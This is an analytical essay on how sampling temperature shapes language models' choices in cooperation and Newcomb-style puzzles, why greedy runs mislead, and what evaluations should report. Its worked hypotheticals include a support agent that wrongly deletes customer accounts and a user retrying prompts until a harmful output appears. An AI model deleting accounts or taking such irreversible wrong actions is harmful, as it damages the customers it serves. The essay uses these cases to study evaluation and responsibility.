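The three opening tokens rank in the same order at every temperature. The most likely one leads to cooperation, and the other two lead to defection. Together, those two are more likely than the cooperation opening until the temperature falls below about 0.38, when cooperation becomes more common than defection.

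Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily find the most likely text either. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, write the greedy answer as the most probable output overall, but note that in practice programs choose it token by token. Suppose ten equally likely texts can follow the cooperative opening, while only one text can follow each of the other openings. Each cooperative text then has probability 0.04, and the most likely text, at 0.35, ends in defection. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises cooperation from 40% to 46%, because temperature applies to each token. If it applied to whole texts, cooperation would fall to 8%.

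### Does temperature 0 show the model's real choice?

People often run a model at temperature 0 to find out what it "really" thinks. The random number used in sampling is not one of the model's reasons, so removing it seems a natural way to see what the weights and context produce alone. This works when the answer is one token. It also works when the trace has a single two-way fork, because the greedy run then takes the branch that most sampled runs take.

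In the three-opening example, however, the greedy run cooperates although most sampled runs defect, much as a candidate can win an election with 40% when two similar rivals split the vote. Taking the top-ranked next word at each step doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision, because that word may have as little to do with the merits of cooperating as the opening brackets that shifted some of GPT-3.5's answers.

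Some models also work worse at low temperatures. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models, and warns that lower values can cause looping or poorer results, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. A greedy run that loops and then defects is poor evidence of what the model would choose when it works properly.

Joshi and colleagues argue against relying on greedy runs because a language model gives a distribution over texts, and a single canonical output leaves out most of it. They tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and on reworded versions of the same questions. For each model, they divided average accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means that rewording did not change average accuracy. A Claude model scored between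 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with sampling.

The comparison doesn't isolate temperature, though. The researchers took one answer per question in the greedy condition, but in the sampled condition they drew ten at a temperature of 0.7 and used the most common one. Voting can improve accuracy by itself, and the most common answer can differ from the greedy one. For the model with three openings, ten draws at that temperature would favour defection 56% of the time and tie 22% of the time, while the greedy answer is always to cooperate. The models tested, which range from LLaMA-2 to GPT-4o, are also outdated.

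Joshi and colleagues claim that safety tests using greedy decoding miss rare but dangerous outputs. This claim needs less evidence because it follows from how greedy decoding works. If a harmful act depends on a token with a 1% chance, and another token is more likely at that point, greedy decoding will never produce the act. At temperature 1, the act would occur about 10,000 times in a million runs.

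Few published studies, if any, measure how temperature changes current models' choices in decision theory puzzles. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* asked models to state percentages. If the experimenter then draws a choice from those percentages, temperature doesn't affect the draw, but it still affects the reasoning trace that leads to the percentages. Repeating the games at several temperatures could show how much of a model's mixture of choices comes from the sampler, but many providers no longer let outsiders set the temperature.

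### Why temperature 0 still varies

Temperature 0 also does not guarantee the same text twice. Thinking Machines got 80 different texts from 1,000 greedy runs, and the most common text appeared only 78 times. The company points out that the server is deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests, but an individual user controls only their own.

In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model is completing a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and something else, and it gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which can swap the two probabilities and make greedy decoding choose "butter". If the near-tie were between cooperating and defecting, the model's choice could depend on how many other people were using the server. At temperature 1, the same swap would lower the chance of "eggs" by only a tenth of a percentage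 point. So when two tokens are nearly tied, the sampling distribution is much more stable than the greedy choice.

Joshi and colleagues also cite research from 2024 in which repeated greedy runs of one test suite differed in accuracy by ten percentage points or more. That research covers earlier models, but the cause of this variation remains.

Small rounding differences can also matter in training, where they build up. Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train a model on math problems, with slightly different arithmetic for sampling and for computing updates. Reward collapsed partway through unless the company corrected for the mismatch. When it made the sampling and training probabilities identical to the last bit, training went smoothly without a correction.

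Operators can make a model's output repeatable, but the model then runs more slowly. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with its improved deterministic version, a slowdown of about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding similar deterministic routines to SGLang, a program for serving models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang also lets the caller give each request its own seed, which makes runs repeatable at temperatures above 0. A run at temperature 1 with a known seed can therefore be easier to reproduce than a run at temperature 0 on an ordinary server.

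### Who may still set it

Anthropic first restricted the temperature setting, then removed it. In October 2025, it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they could set either temperature or top-p, but not both. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Opus 4.7 returns an error for any value other than the default, and Anthropic added that temperature 0 had never guaranteed identical outputs. The software developer Simon Willison lists the same removal among the changes in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a page that compares the company's models, lists adaptive thinking as always on for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so developers can't switch off reasoning in those two models to get back to the simple one-token case.

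Whether a caller can change the temperature of an OpenAI model depends on whether the model reasons. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that rejected a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, users compiled a table of the settings each model accepts. Reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 allows them, but only when the caller turns off reasoning by setting the reasoning effort to "none", and OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.4 is the same.

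In 2026 Google went beyond advising developers to leave the temperature at 1.0. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores any custom temperature, and its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests adjusting the thinking level instead for more predictable output. That advice fits the similarity experiment, where more reasoning effort removed most of Gemini 3 Flash's intermediate cooperation rates.

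The software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out in a post on Google's change that an application's old requests can still go through even though one of the settings it relied on no longer does anything. A researcher could ask Gemini 3.6 Flash for greedy answers, receive sampled ones, and publish them as results at temperature 0, whereas Opus 4.7 would return an error.

Callers have full control over the temperature of models with public weights, because they can run those models on their own machines. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found no temperature control for only 33 of its 205 models, but those 33 include many of the models people most want to study.

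When a provider fixes the temperature, it becomes responsible for everything that shapes the distribution except the context. An outsider who can only collect answers at that temperature can't tell whether a model two-boxes 27% of the time because of its training or its sampler, and for most purposes doesn't need to. The softmax formula uses only the ratio of each logit to the temperature, z/T, so a model with a gap of 2 logits between two answers at T = 2 behaves exactly like one with a gap of 1 at T = 1.

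Callers of such a model can still change how often an act happens. They write the prompt, usually choose the reasoning effort, and can discard an answer and ask again. Suppose an agent refuses a refund in 27% of runs, and its operator reruns each refusal up to twice. Only 2% of customers are then refused at the same temperature.

### Dividing responsibility for one act

Suppose a company's support agent must choose between repairing an account and deleting it, and answers in one token. Deletion is the wrong choice, and its logit is 4 lower than that of repair. The operator has raised the temperature from the default of 1 to 2 to make the agent's conversation livelier, and the agent deletes somebody's account.

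| Temperature | Chance of deletion | Deletions in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 34 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1,799 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11,920 |

The developer is responsible for the gap of 4. With a gap of 12, there would have been about 250 deletions even at T = 2. The operator is responsible for multiplying the deletions by more than six. The seed determined which customers lost their accounts.

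The deletion needed all of these contributions, so they aren't shares that add up to the whole. We can still calculate how often the operator's change made the difference. The default setting, T = 1, would have produced 1,799 of the 11,920 deletions anyway, about 15%, so there is an 85% chance that a deletion picked at random would not have happened without the change.

If the operator recorded the seed, it may be possible to tell whether the raised temperature caused a particular customer's account to be deleted. In the description of sampling as a contest of noisy scores, deletion wins at T = 2 when its noise exceeds the noise on "repair" by more than 2, and at T = 1 when it does so by more than 4. If the difference was 3, the agent deleted the account because of the raised temperature. If it was 5, the agent would have deleted the account at the default setting too. This method fails for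 a long reasoning trace, because a different temperature would probably have changed an early word, and the two texts would have differed from then on.

Usually nobody is to blame for the seed, since nobody knew what it would produce, but that changes if someone picks it knowing the result. An operator who holds a watermark key and runs the model in advance could choose which customers lose their accounts. A malicious user without a key can get a similar result by retrying, since a hundred fresh attempts at T = 1 would produce at least one deletion 84% of the time. In both cases, much of the responsibility shifts from the model to the person who chose among its samples.

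Lowering the temperature isn't always the careful choice. If deletion had the higher logit by 1, the agent would delete 73% of accounts at T = 1 and all of them at T = 0, so an operator who lowered the temperature to make the agent dependable would make it wrong every time. An operator can also go wrong by testing at one temperature and deploying at another. If someone tests the model with three openings at T = 0 and then runs it at T = 1, defection appears in none of the tests and in 60% of the real cases. The weights made defection likely, but the operator could have detected it by testing at T = 1.

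### Part of the agent or part of its environment

Two runs of the same weights at different temperatures have different policies, and in the puzzles this affects what each of them earns. When two copies play the twin prisoner's dilemma, each with a 1-logit lead for cooperating, a copy at T = 1 cooperates with probability 0.73 and a copy at T = 0.5 with probability 0.88. The first averages 1.03 points and the second 0.58. If both ran at T = 0.5, each would average 0.88. Someone who built a Newcomb predictor from the weights alone would also get an agent's choice probabilities wrong if they guessed its temperature wrongly.

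The way training works also supports counting the temperature as part of the agent. A trainer draws samples at a particular temperature and adjusts the logits to suit that temperature. When a lone defector gets 10 and the trainer scores pairs of copies together, training at T = 1 stops at about 56% cooperation, the best policy for that game. If an operator then runs the model at T = 0.5, it cooperates 62% of the time. At T = 0 it always cooperates and averages 1 point instead of about 2.5.

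However, the model ordinarily has no access to the temperature setting, and an operator can change it between requests without altering anything the model learned. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* lists what two language-model agents would have to share to be exactly the same agent: the base model, the rounding of its weights, the software that organises the agent's work, and the instructions in its prompt. The list omits temperature. This seems to conflict with the paper's theory that exact copies play the same strategy, because copies at different temperatures can assign different probabilities to the same acts.

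Cooper and colleagues' story of Dorothea shows how the environmental view would work. Her medication makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. They define her policy as what she does when the medication isn't interfering, and include its effect in the description of the problem. If her policy is to cooperate, she counts as always cooperating, although she actually cooperates only 90% of the time. Similarly, a language model's disposition would be a curve that gives its probability of cooperating at every temperature. For the model with three openings, the curve runs from 37% at T = 2 to 100% at T = 0.

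The choice between the two views can reasonably depend on who controls the temperature. If the provider fixes it, everyone who uses the model gets it at that temperature, so there is no reason to treat the setting as separate from the agent. If callers can change it, a single rate describes the model only as one operator runs it, and the curve is more informative. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user Manuel_Cojulun found that the model's temperature was locked on Google's website for trying out models but adjustable through the programming interface. Oddly, the setting would then belong to the agent on the website and to its environment everywhere else. That seems acceptable, since people using the two are dealing with different systems.

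### What an evaluation has to report

"The model cooperates with its copies" is a claim about a disposition, and nobody can check it without knowing the conditions. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards of reproducibility. The strictest requires the same text, bit for bit, and the loosest requires only the same meaning or outcome, whatever the wording. The middle standard, *distributional reproducibility*, requires repeated runs to produce each outcome at about the same rate. Someone checking a disposition needs this middle standard. Two laboratories can get different texts from every run and still agree that a model cooperates about 70% of the time. Two identical greedy texts would show them only what the model does in a greedy run.

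An evaluator has to publish the number of runs and the count of every outcome, including refusals and answers that nobody could classify. A majority verdict isn't enough, because "mostly cooperates" could mean 51% or 99%. The evaluator should also report the counts separately for each prompt, since a small change of wording can reverse a model's answer.

The evaluator also has to report the temperature that the provider actually applied, along with top-p and the reasoning effort. If the provider ignores or refuses the setting, the evaluator should write "provider's default". Where callers can choose the temperature, the evaluator should test the one that people will use in deployment and one or two others, so that readers can see how sharply the model's decisions change with temperature. Greedy decoding also needs several runs, because a near-tie can come out differently when the server is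 busy.

Finally, the report needs the exact model version and the date. Joshi and colleagues note that companies may replace a model without changing its name, and that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help developers notice changes. A checkable result might be that in 100 fresh runs of this prompt, on this version and date, at the provider's default temperature and high reasoning effort, the model took one box 73 times, took both 25 times and gave no clear answer twice. Anyone with access to the same version can repeat the runs and see whether their counts are compatible with these.
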